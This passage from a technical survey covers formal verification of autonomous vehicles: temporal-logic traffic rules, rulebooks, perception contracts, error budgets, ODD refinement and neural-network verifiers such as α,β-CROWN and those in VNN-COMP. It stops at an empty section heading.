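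They worked in four steps. They extracted the relevant rules from the legal sources and restated each one precisely in ordinary language, including when it applies. They then defined the terms it uses, such as "in the same lane" or "in front of", and finally combined these terms into a formula. The formulas are in metric temporal logic, which has the same timed operators as STL but works with statements that are true or false. Their rule on following distance amounts to:

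always ( if a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it did not begin to cut in during the last 3 s, then the gap exceeds the safe distance )

The condition includes the exception for a cut-in, as *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) also does. Like the response rule, this exception protects the follower from unfair blame. Under this formula, the follower has no obligation for three seconds and is then judged only on the gap. Under the response rule, the follower must brake within half a second but can take as long as necessary to restore the gap.

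Other formulas in the set cover speed limits, stopping, overtaking on the right and the emergency lane that drivers must form in a traffic jam. Another prohibits unnecessary braking. If nothing is ahead, a car may not brake harder than 2 m/s², so a car that brakes at 4 m/s² for an obstacle that its perception system falsely detected violates this rule.

Maierhofer and colleagues explain that legal language is vague because courts must be able to judge cases in which evidence is missing. A formula, however, must define terms such as a "sufficient" distance or a "slightly higher" speed. They take "slightly higher" to mean less than 5.55 m/s (20 km/h) faster. A car in a queue may pass traffic on its left only at slightly higher speed, so under this definition it complies at 5.5 m/s faster and breaks the law at 5.6 m/s faster, though no court would distinguish between the two.

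Some of the numbers have no obvious basis in the law. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, require a car to stand still for 3 s at a stop sign, although the sign requires drivers only to stop and give way. They count any speed up to 0.1 m/s as standing still, ten times the tolerance in the motorway rules.

The parameter values in a rule can matter more than its formula. For following distance, the motorway rules use maximum braking of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for other vehicles, with a reaction time of 0.3 s. Two cars at 20 m/s then need a gap of about 7 m, while the running example requires 40.4 m, although the formula would look the same. Even with these permissive values, only 63% of the recorded motorway vehicles kept their distance.

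The sentences from the second step are in ordinary language, so lawyers can review them. However, the values for phrases such as "predefined time" are in a separate list of parameters, so a review of the wording doesn't cover them. Keeping the values separate does let a regulator change a number without rewriting the rule. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) had already split the work this way in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. They first wrote the rules abstractly, then made each term concrete and used a theorem prover to verify this second stage.

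The intersection rules still leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and they assume the car has a clear view of the junction.

### Ranking rules that conflict

A car cannot always obey every rule. When a pedestrian is walking along the edge of a narrow road with a solid centre line, the car can stay in its lane and pass too close, cross the line and leave enough room, or stay behind and make almost no progress. If engineers join the rules with "and", all three options violate the combined rule, and the minimum of the individual rules' robustness values gives no sensible way to choose an option.

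In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking the rules instead, and used the method on cars that the company nuTonomy was developing. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule measures how badly a drive violates it, and a negative robustness value can serve as this measure. One drive is better than another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates a higher-ranked rule less.

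If clearance from pedestrians ranks above staying in lane, and staying in lane above reaching the destination, the car stays behind the pedestrian. If reaching the destination ranks above staying in lane instead, the car crosses the line to pass. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that two rules can also be equivalent, or incomparable, in which case the order is incomplete. If lane keeping and progress are incomparable, the rulebook forbids passing too close but doesn't determine whether the car should stay behind the pedestrian or cross the line.

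Under a strict ranking, a centimetre of missing clearance outweighs any violation of a lower-ranked rule, however large, so a small error in the pedestrian's estimated position can change the decision. Engineers can reduce this sensitivity with tolerances, but somebody then has to justify those values too. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes an older approach to the problem that uses deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, and treats laws as duties that a driver may sometimes break with justification.

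### Rules for lists of detected objects

All these formulas take quantities such as the gap as given. A detector instead outputs a list of objects, each with a class, a confidence score and a bounding box, and the list can change length with every frame. STL cannot express "for every object in this frame".

Dokhanchi and colleagues designed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 to fill this gap. In TQTL, engineers can write formulas that select an object in a frame, store the time, and compare the object with later detections. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* extends TQTL to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can also express how regions overlap. With STPL, engineers can require an object's bounding box to overlap its earlier position, so a detected car that jumps across the image between frames violates the requirement.

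A requirement that objects must not vanish looks like this in words:

always, for every object A: if A was not in the previous frame, then A is also in each of the next two frames that fall within 1 s

The requirement that a class must not change is similar:

always, for every object A that has a class: whenever A appears in a later frame, it has the same class

A longer version gives the detector one second to classify a new object. If this is too strict, engineers can require the correct class in only, say, four out of five frames.

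STPL's developers tried such formulas on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. The detector classified one road user as a cyclist in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third, although the bounding box had hardly moved. In the fifth frame, a tracking error attached the same identifier to a nearby pedestrian's box. The formula flags both changes but does not distinguish between them, because it assumes that each object keeps its identifier.

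None of this requires ground truth, because the checks only compare the output with itself. They can also find mistakes in data that engineers use as ground truth. One formula requires that if a confidently detected object disappears while away from the edge of the image, another object be hiding it. STPL's developers ran it on the KITTI labels and found inconsistent use of the label "largely occluded" in 17 of 21 recordings. For one recording of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds. In the full logic, the time to check a formula may grow exponentially, but a restricted form avoids this.

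A consistency check can also expose a missed object after the fact. In a scene from nuScenes, another public dataset, an approaching car was visible to the camera, but the lidar, a laser scanner, returned no points from it, and the labels did not include it until the next frame. A car cannot appear from nowhere at close range, so a formula requiring every oncoming car to have been present in the previous frame flags the miss.

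Some of these rules need exceptions. Another STPL formula requires the bounding box of a detected car on the left, driving in the same direction, to contain some lidar points unless the car is hidden from view. In a second nuScenes scene, a car was hidden behind another for two frames, and the system kept reporting it although its box contained no lidar points. The scene satisfies the formula because of the exception. Without it, the formula would penalise trackers for continuing to report hidden cars, which they often should do.

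### Consistent and wrong

An estimate can pass these checks and still be inaccurate. Suppose the gap estimated from the following car's camera is always 5 m too large. The car ahead is still detected in every frame, keeps its class and moves smoothly. Even the closing speed calculated from successive estimates is correct, because the constant error cancels.

The envelope formula can call an unsafe gap safe if it is evaluated on the estimated gap. With a safe distance of 51.3 m behind a lead car at 15 m/s, an estimated gap of 55 m gives a robustness value of +3.7 m, while the true gap of 50 m gives −1.3 m. However, the minimums and maximums used to compute robustness do not enlarge errors. If the gap estimate is never off by more than 5 m and the speeds are correct, the robustness value of "the gap is always safe" is never off by more than 5 m either. A value above 5 m would therefore prove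 that the true gap was always safe, but +3.7 m is too small to prove it.

Objects that the network never reports are a bigger problem. "For every object" covers only objects on the list, so a detector that returned an empty list in every frame would satisfy both requirements above. STPL's developers state that these formulas assume the detector always detects objects, but that assumption is what is in doubt for the following car.

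The checks can also penalise an improvement. If a network labels the car ahead a cyclist for ten frames and then corrects itself, it violates the rule against changing class, although it would have satisfied that rule by repeating the mistake.

A formula about perception accuracy has to include the true value of whatever is being estimated. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta wrote such a formula in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*. It applied to a car on a simulated motorway and limited the error in other vehicles' estimated positions along the road to 2 m. The simulator supplied the true positions. A second formula required the controller to brake whenever the estimates indicated danger. After a simulated crash, they could see which formula had failed and therefore which component was at fault. Their method also requires a proof that the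 component formulas together rule out a crash, under stated assumptions about the other cars.

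## How much perception error the envelope allows

The limit on error in an estimated distance has to come from the safety envelope, because a temporal-logic formula can express a limit of 2 m but can't justify choosing 2 m over 5 m. When one car follows another, the RSS formula gives the extra gap that each kind of perception error requires, so engineers can draw up an error budget before they test any network.

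### An error budget for the following car

The minimum gap of 40.4 m at 20 m/s assumes perfect perception. Its calculation subtracts the 25 m in which the lead car can stop, and that distance depends on an estimated speed. Suppose perception may overestimate that speed by up to 1 m/s. A lead car that seems to be doing 20 m/s may then be doing only 19. It would stop in 19²/16 = 22.6 m instead of 25 m, so the follower needs

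10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 22.6 = 42.8 m

If perception may also overestimate the gap by up to 2 m, the measured gap must be at least 42.8 + 2 = 44.8 m.

Delay costs more. If perception is exact but detects the lead car half a second late, the response time doubles to 1 s and the required true gap is

20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

Of the additional 16.1 m, 10 m is the distance the car covers in the extra half-second at its original speed. The rest comes from acceleration, because a car that detects nothing ahead may speed up. To allow for all three errors at once, the car needs a measured gap of 60.9 m.

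Underestimating the gap or the lead car's speed is safe but makes the car overcautious, because the car adds the full margin to whatever it measures. If it underestimates the gap by 2 m and the lead car's speed by 1 m/s, it keeps a true gap of 49.1 m when 40.4 m would be enough.

A budget also fixes the earlier case, in which the lead car was doing 15 m/s and the follower measured a true gap of 50 m as 55 m. With a 5 m allowance for error in the gap, the follower starts its proper response when the measured gap falls below 56.3 m instead of 51.3 m, so it brakes at a reading of 55 m. The roboticist Luca Carlone told Quanta Magazine that perception only has to be "good enough so as not to put safety at risk".

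But the effect of an error depends on the situation. Overestimating the lead car's speed by 1 m/s takes 2.4 m off the gap at 20 m/s and 3.7 m at 30 m/s. A fixed budget requires the same accuracy at a gap of 200 m as at 45 m, although a 5 m error at 200 m endangers nobody. A fixed budget also cannot cover a missed car, because the error then has no upper limit.

### The two conditions of a perception contract

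A perception contract makes the permitted error depend on the true state. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, introduced the term. The contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. With C for the control invariant set, E for the environmental conditions under consideration, and the other symbols as before, it has to meet two conditions:

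- Conformance: for every x in C and every e in E, the estimate h(s(x, e)) is in M(x).
- Correctness: for every x in C, every estimate y in M(x) and every allowed w, the next state f(x, g(y), w) is in C.

Conformance and correctness together imply safety. Suppose the car is in C at step t. By conformance, the network's estimate is in M(x(t)). By correctness, the controller's reaction to any estimate in that set keeps the car in C at step t + 1. So a car that starts in C stays in C, which contains no unsafe states.

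Either condition is easy to meet alone, but a useful contract has to make M(x) large enough for the network to conform and small enough for the controller to be correct. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, all networks conform, but no controller that relies on the estimates is correct. If M(x) contains only the true value, a good controller is correct, but no real network conforms.

Correctness involves only the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, so engineers can prove it with established verification tools. Only conformance involves the camera and the network. Astorga and colleagues add that the model of the surroundings must cover everything the real surroundings can do. The model can still be simple. For example, it may let the car skid up to some limit without describing the wet road that causes the skid.

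### Why the permitted error depends on the state

A simplified car-following example shows how much stricter a uniform error bound is than necessary. Both cars drive at 20 m/s, perception measures both speeds correctly, the brakes act instantly, and the controller decides ten times a second. At these speeds, the controller brakes at 4 m/s² if the estimated gap is below 30 m. Otherwise, it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

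For a car that reacts without delay, the invariant set requires a true gap of at least 25 m. Suppose the controller accelerates for a tenth of a second while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The follower is still in the set afterwards if the true gap was at least 28 m at the start. The most permissive contract for this controller is therefore:

- If the true gap is 28 m or more, M(x) contains every estimate.
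- If the true gap is between 25 m and 28 m, M(x) contains every estimate below 30 m.

A uniform bound must be strict enough for the most demanding state, a true gap just under 28 m, where the network may overestimate by only about 2 m. The bound is therefore about 2 m everywhere. A network that reads 60 m as 70 m breaks this bound but satisfies the contract. At 60 m the contract also permits the network to miss the lead car, because the follower can still brake in the next cycle. If the network keeps missing the car, the error violates the contract once the true gap falls below 28 m.

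The same reasoning applies to steering. Astorga and colleagues point out that a car centered in its lane and parallel to it can tolerate a larger error than one near the edge or at an angle. Mitra and colleagues report that uniform bounds work in fairly constant surroundings but become too restrictive as conditions vary more.

### Building a contract from labelled images

The contract for the simplified car fits in two lines because its controller makes a single comparison. With a steering controller and several estimated quantities, the set of tolerable errors can be too complicated to write down simply. Astorga and colleagues also doubt that people can predict the errors a network will make in each situation. Researchers therefore compute contracts by running the network on images with known ground truth and recording each estimate with the true value.

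Hsieh and colleagues proposed such a construction in 2021. They wanted a stand-in for perception that was provably safe, close to the real network and simple enough for engineers to understand. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, divide the states into cells and build the contract in each cell as follows:

1. Linear regression on the labelled images finds the network's average estimate for each true value. This centre includes any bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far to the left.
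2. An optimisation program finds the estimate closest to the centre that would make the controller violate the invariant.
3. The contract accepts every estimate that is closer to the centre than this one.

In each cell, the contract has the form

M(x) = { y : ‖y − (A·z + b)‖ ≤ r }

where z is the true value of the quantities that the network estimates, A and b define the centre, and r is the radius. Correctness is built in, because the radius always stops short of the nearest dangerous estimate. The data then show how many of the network's estimates lie inside.

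Astorga and colleagues express the contract as a decision tree instead of cells and circles. A learning program proposes a tree that accepts all the recorded pairs of true value and estimate. A verifier then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner uses this counterexample to propose a new tree, and the process repeats until the verifier finds no more. In one region of their lane-keeping example, the contract adds the true offset, the true heading angle and the estimates of both, and applies different inequalities depending on whether the sum reaches 0.163. An engineer would be unlikely to think of this rule, but a program can check a recorded drive against it immediately.

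### Lane keeping and crop rows

Hsieh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, in a straight lane 4 m wide. The network LaneNet estimated the car's heading and its offset from the lane centre. They considered offsets of up to 1.2 m and headings of up to 15°, and divided this range of states into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell, they collected at least 300 test images from roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn.

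With 160 cells, the contract contained more than 90% of the network's estimates in several of them. Smaller cells helped because a straight line fits the network's behaviour better over a short range, and because the worst state in a cell determines the radius for the whole cell. Restricting the test to two-lane roads also raised the scores.

The score was close to zero around the lane centre, where the car is safest, because the invariant required the combined error in position and heading never to grow. A car that is already centred and straight can satisfy this only if the estimate is almost exact. Hsieh and colleagues then used a looser invariant, which required the combined error only to stay below a fixed limit. The low scores disappeared at the centre but remained in two corners of the grid, where the car is both far from the centre and badly aligned.

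Astorga and colleagues had the same problem with an invariant that required the car to move towards the centre line at every step. Even an accurate network may misjudge which side of the line the car is on when the car is very close to it. They solved this by applying the requirement only when the car was far enough from the line. An invariant that works with perfect perception may therefore need to be loosened before a real network can satisfy a contract based on it.

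To check the proof, Hsieh and colleagues inserted the contract into the controller's C code. They then used CBMC, a verification tool for C programs, to confirm that the code preserved the invariant for every estimate in the contract. They also ran 50 3-second simulations in which random estimates from the coarsest contract replaced LaneNet's output. On average, the car's true position and heading errors were close to those with LaneNet.

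The second system was CropFollow, which steers a farm robot between rows of plants. The robot was unsafe if it strayed more than 0.38 m from the middle of the row or turned more than 30° from the row's direction. The simulated fields contained corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Scores were again low near the middle of the row and better in smaller cells, although the network, controller and vehicle dynamics all differed from the car's.

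These results are encouraging for slow vehicles in simple surroundings. The GEM drove at 2.8 m/s, a seventh of the following car's speed, with no other traffic. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of estimated quantities. Hsieh and colleagues tried a coarser division based on the size of the combined error, in which the number of levels does not depend on the number of quantities.

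### Shrinking the conditions until the contract holds

If a network conforms poorly, the conditions may be at fault. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use this to discover an ODD. They let the data determine the size of the contract and then test whether it is correct:

1. Sample states and conditions from a wide range, and fit a contract that contains a chosen share of the network's estimates.
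2. Compute every state that the vehicle could reach if perception returned any estimate in the contract.
3. If all these states lie within the envelope, accept the conditions as an ODD.
4. If they all lie outside it at some moment, report a counterexample.
5. If only some lie outside, split the starting states into smaller groups, remove conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and start again.

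The range must always include one nominal condition in which the vehicle works. Li and colleagues prove that the procedure ends if the contract converges to the network's actual behaviour as the conditions narrow, and if the vehicle satisfies or violates its envelope by some margin.

The first study applied the method to a simulated aircraft landing by camera. A network finds known points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The approach begins 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and a speed of 10 m/s. The envelope is a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, and an aircraft that leaves them must abandon the landing. A second study used a drone that flies through a series of gates. Both simulations ran the actual perception software.

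| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Conformance required | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the sampled data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated runs in the ODD | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Runs inside the ODD that stayed in the envelope | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Runs outside the ODD that left the envelope | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

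The landing ODD has an irregular shape that engineers would probably not have guessed. As expected, the procedure removed many of the very dark and very bright conditions. But it also removed a region of nearly normal ambient light where sun glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. With the sun at the same angle and much less ambient light, the network worked reliably because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. A rule such as "daylight only" would have admitted the glare and excluded some safe conditions.

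For a second set of starting positions, the procedure found a counterexample instead of an ODD. All 30 landings simulated from that counterexample left the envelope, so engineers can also use the method to find out that a vehicle needs a different approach path or better perception.

Thirty successes in thirty landings are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. The results from outside the ODD are more informative because they show that the procedure mostly removed conditions that really were dangerous.

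An ODD found this way covers only the factors that somebody chose to vary. Miao and colleagues assume that experts can name the dominant ones for a given system. For the following car, they might name rain, fog and low sun, but a dirty lens could matter just as much. The vehicle must also tell whether it is inside the ODD. This is fairly easy for the sun's angle, which depends on time, place and heading, and harder for fog density.

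### Contracts for stability

A vehicle can stay in its envelope and still drive badly. For example, the following car could keep swinging between gaps of 45 m and 80 m without breaking any safety rule. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) extends contracts to stability, meaning that the vehicle settles close to its intended path.

Their tool is a Lyapunov function, a standard device in control theory. It is a function V of the state that is small near the target and larger elsewhere. If V keeps falling whenever the vehicle is outside the target region, the vehicle approaches that region. Conformance stays as before, but correctness becomes

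∇V(x) · f(x, y) ≤ −W(x) for every x outside the target region and every y in M(x)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes when the controller acts on estimate y, so the left-hand side is the rate at which V changes. W is positive outside the target region, so V must fall there for every estimate the contract allows the network to return. V need not fall inside the region, which avoids the problem the lane-keeping studies had around the lane centre.

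The aircraft is again landing by camera, and to be in the target region it must be within 3.6 m of its reference path. To check the condition, Li and colleagues divide the states into a fine grid and use the program CROWN to compute a guaranteed upper bound on the rate of change of V in each cell. If the bound isn't negative everywhere outside the target region, they narrow the environmental conditions and fit a new contract. They found contracts and ODDs with simulated images and also with Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, in which they varied the brightness and the snow.

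Stability concerns long-run behavior, but an approach of 2.3 km at 10 m/s lasts only 230 s. Li and colleagues require V to fall by at least 0.001 per second, which guarantees a fall of only 0.23 in that time. An aircraft that is 5 m off its path needs a fall of about 6 to reach the target region. It may well get there much sooner than this rate implies, but the stability condition does not guarantee that it will before touchdown. The model is also simplified in that the controller sets the aircraft's speed and turning rates directly.

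### Proved correctness, measured conformance

All these studies prove correctness mathematically but measure conformance empirically. Proving conformance for a real camera would require a complete description of the images it might produce in each true state. Mitra and colleagues note that tools for verifying neural networks cannot prove conformance on their own. These tools relate a network's output to its input, while a contract relates the output to the true state of the world, which is not part of the input.

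The safety proof requires every estimate to conform, so 92.4% conformance does not satisfy it. That figure also does not mean that 92.4% of landings are safe. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading their score as a probability of safety, because they sampled states and conditions evenly, while in real driving some are more common than others. In the simulated landings, about 14 of the roughly 1,000 estimates per approach fell outside the contract, and the aircraft stayed in its envelope anyway. Meeting the contract is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so an estimate that breaks it may do no harm. However, the proof no longer applies to that run. One of the 30 landings did leave the set of states that Li and colleagues had calculated as reachable.

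Even the measured share is uncertain, because it comes from a sample. Both groups use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the true share p can fall below the measured share p̂ after n independent samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 300 images and 90% confidence, the allowance is 6.2 percentage points, so a measured rate of 92% implies a true rate of at least about 86%. The 90% confidence applies to each cell separately, so up to 16 of 160 cells could be expected to have true rates below their limits. The landing study used 40,000 samples. It needed about 34,500 for an allowance of one percentage point at 99.9% confidence, and would have needed a hundred times as many for an allowance of a tenth of a point.

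The inequality also assumes that the contract was fixed before sampling, whereas Li and colleagues fit it to the same samples. The effect is probably small with so much data, but a certifier would want a fresh test set.

A change in conditions is a more serious problem. The same landing contract scored 92.4% on the sampled data and 98.6% along simulated approaches because the states and conditions occurred in different proportions. A new airport or a different season could also lower the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are meaningful only while the data distribution stays the same. Conformal prediction, which *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies to aircraft taxiing, produces a set of estimates that contains the true value with a chosen probability, but it also requires new data to resemble the old.

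Miao and colleagues tried to make their 45 unsafe cruise-control scenarios safe by using a contract in reverse, inferring from each estimate the true states that could have produced it. This preserved safety in 33 scenarios. They attribute the 12 failures to imperfect conformance, because the contract they had learned from data did not always contain the true state.

More testing can at least strengthen the evidence. Astorga and colleagues suggest driving where extra sensors measure the ground truth and checking every estimate against the contract. This is stricter than checking whether the vehicle stays safe. A car on a dry road may stay safe despite an error that would cause a crash at higher speed or in the wet. The contract covers those situations too, so the check flags the error even when no crash occurs.

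### Assumptions derived without the network

In these studies, the errors of a particular network determine the shape of the contract. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts instead from the rest of the vehicle, modelling the controller and dynamics as a finite-state system. It first checks that the vehicle is safe with perfect perception, then lets perception return any estimate and computes which sequences of estimates keep the vehicle safe. Any network that satisfies the resulting assumption keeps the vehicle safe. The assumption is also the weakest possible, meaning that it rules out only behaviour that could lead to a violation.

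The contract for the simplified following car also comes from the controller and the dynamics alone, but it applies to each estimate separately. An assumption about sequences of estimates can express more. For example, it could allow the network to miss the lead car for a few cycles in a row but not for many.

| | Perception contract learned from data | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Needs labelled images | Yes | No |
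| Available before the network exists | No | Yes |
| After retraining the network | Engineers must measure conformance again and may need a new contract | The assumption stays the same |
| Model of the vehicle | Continuous states | Finite number of states |
| What it says about a particular network | Where its estimates usually fall | Nothing until somebody tests the network |

Developers can use a weakest assumption as a requirement when they order or train a network. They can also break it into local, contract-like rules that relate the true state to the estimate, and use these as test cases. Mitra and colleagues describe a related tool, PACTI, that derives the requirement on perception from one contract for the whole vehicle and another for its controller.

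A weakest assumption may be far too complicated to understand, and it is hard to apply to vehicles with many continuous quantities because it requires a finite number of states. It also gives no probabilities. A learned contract shows the cells and lighting conditions in which a network tends to fail, which helps engineers decide what to improve.

Neither approach shows that the real camera meets the requirement. Completing the proof would require showing that the camera and the network together satisfy the weakest assumption in every state and condition. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* does not attempt this, and instead uses the assumption to train, test and monitor the network.

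## Proving properties of the network and the camera together

Proving conformance, rather than measuring it on samples, requires a tool that can analyze a whole set of images at once and a mathematical model that turns a state into images. The tools exist and keep getting faster, but the models cover only simplified scenes. Each proof therefore applies to drawn or generated images, and its value depends on how closely these match what a real camera records.

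### What a verifier computes

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs, a claim about the outputs and a time limit. It returns a proof that the claim holds for every input in the set, a counterexample (an input for which the claim fails), or no answer if it runs out of time.

Suppose a toy network estimates the gap to the car ahead from the brightness of two pixels, x1 and x2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its two neurons use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

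a = ReLU( x1 − x2 )

b = ReLU( x1 + x2 − 1 )

estimated gap = 50 + 15·a + 15·b

If both pixels are at 0.5, the estimate is 50 m. The claim is that the estimate never exceeds 55 m when each pixel changes by up to 0.1. The simplest way to check this is to pass intervals through the network instead of single numbers:

1. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so a lies between 0 and 0.2.
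3. x1 + x2 − 1 also lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so b lies between 0 and 0.2.
4. The estimate therefore lies between 50 m and 56 m.

An upper bound of 56 m neither proves the claim nor refutes it. The bound is too high because a reaches 0.2 only when x2 is 0.4, and b reaches 0.2 only when x2 is 0.6. If the verifier splits the range of x2 at 0.5, b is at most 0.1 in the lower half and a is at most 0.1 in the upper half. The estimate is then at most 54.5 m in both halves, which proves the claim. This technique is called branch and bound. If the claim had been that the estimate never exceeds 52 m, the verifier could have returned the counterexample x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.4, which gives 53 m.

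Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the inputs. Over the whole range, a is at most 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.1 and b is at most 0.5·(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.1. Adding these two bounds cancels x2 and gives x1 − 0.3, which is at most 0.3. This gives 54.5 m without any splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines such linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

Other tools treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases, positive or zero, and search the combinations with methods from logic solvers. With n undecided neurons, there can be 2ⁿ combinations. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running times in the worst case.

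### What local robustness leaves out

The claim about the toy network is an example of local robustness, the property that a network's output stays nearly the same for all small changes to one input. For an image z, a pixel tolerance ε and an output tolerance δ, it requires:

|h(z′) − h(z)| ≤ δ for every image z′ that differs from z by at most ε in each pixel

A proof of this property guarantees that neither faint noise nor a disturbance designed by an attacker can shift the estimate by more than δ. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that found sequences of image noise that could make a network steer a taxiing aircraft off the runway.

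But real changes in a scene are rarely small in every pixel. When the lead car's brake lights come on, a few hundred pixels change a lot and the rest hardly change. If engineers make ε large enough to include the brake lights, they also allow every other pixel to change by the same amount. The set may then include images in which the car is unrecognisable, and no useful network could satisfy the claim for every image in the set.

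The condition also compares the network's estimate with another of its own estimates, not with ground truth. If the network returns 55 m for an image taken at 50 m, a robustness proof shows only that it will make a similar error on similar images. A network that returned 55 m for every image would be perfectly robust. Engineers can rule out this case by replacing h(z) with the measured gap for that image, but the proof still covers only images very close to those they have labelled.

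### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, shows which networks verifiers attempt. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Several of these sets involved vision:

| Network | Image size in pixels | Parameters | Claim to check |
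|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified vision transformers | 32 × 32 | About 70,000 | Same class if each pixel changes by 1/255 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same sign after small pixel changes |
| Residual networks for everyday objects | 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class after small pixel changes |
| VGG16 classifier | 224 × 224 | 138 million | Same class after changes to one pixel, several or all |

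The competition also included a version of YOLO, the object detector used by the simulated cruise control in an earlier example. This version's designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the images to 52 × 52 pixels. The claim was that at least one bounding box would still detect the same object after small pixel changes. Proving this would rule out some missed cars, but it wouldn't limit the error in an estimated distance.

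A network can appear in the competition without any tool proving anything about it. Fewer than half of the teams voted to count the transformer, traffic-sign, YOLO and VGG16 problems in the main ranking. In that ranking, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. These totals are weak evidence about vision, because one set contributed 1,080 problems about text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Verification tools are therefore still far from handling the networks used in practice. A car's camera typically records more than a million pixels, and Mitra and colleagues consider most realistic, state-of-the-art networks too large for formal verification.

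Verifiers can also be wrong. SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of bounding them, gave 55 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave none. Some counterexamples refuted a claim on one computer but not on another, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. A certifier therefore may not be able to assume that a proof computed on a server also covers the same network on the car's chip. Proofs are also harder to check than counterexamples, which can be checked easily by running the network on them. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs as evidence.

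Davis et al. (2026) added a lookahead to the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou to choose better splits, and report that it consistently speeds up the search. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show control engineers how to use α,β-CROWN for properties such as stability and safety. They note that many earlier approaches scale poorly to systems with many dimensions.

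VNN-COMP problems mostly concern a single pass through a network. Sasaki and others contrast this with their own category at ARCH-COMP 2026, which covers the closed loop. To use a verifier on a closed loop with image input, engineers have to connect the image to the vehicle's state.

### A camera as geometry

The most direct connection is the pinhole camera model, which treats light as straight rays through a single point. It gives the size of an object in the image as

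size in pixels = focal length in pixels × true size / distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide spans 36 pixels at 50 m and about 33 at 55 m. The following car's 5 m error therefore corresponds to only about three pixels.

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) used a mathematical model of a lidar to prove properties of a robot. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) used a model of a camera to prove properties of a landing aircraft. The camera's images had 16 × 16 pixels, each black or white, and showed only the lines along the two sides of the runway.

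Santa Cruz and Shoukry rewrote the camera model as a ReLU network with hand-set weights, so that a standard verifier could analyse the camera and the controller as one network. The pinhole formula divides by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly, so they avoided the division by describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image. From these points, a ReLU network can compute exactly which pixels the line crosses. It needs 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or 17,408 for the whole image.

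They then divided the aircraft's possible states into 4,096 cubes and proceeded in two steps:

1. Calculate how far the controller's command may differ from its value at the centre of a cube without the aircraft entering an unsafe region during the next 20 time steps, or two seconds of flight.
2. Ask the verifier whether the combined network stays within that difference everywhere in the cube.

The second step is a local robustness check against small changes in the aircraft's position instead of pixel noise, so the result is directly relevant to safety. The controller passed, and each check took 76 s on average. At that rate, checking all 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours, even though the images have a tiny fraction of a real camera's resolution.

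The proof covers every image the pinhole model can produce of this runway, but not haze, shadows, tyre marks or sensor noise. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the absence of noise among the method's limitations. They did not measure how far the line drawings differ from real photographs. Mitra and colleagues add that the camera model is specific to one environment, so a different runway needs a new one.

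### Positions that give the same image

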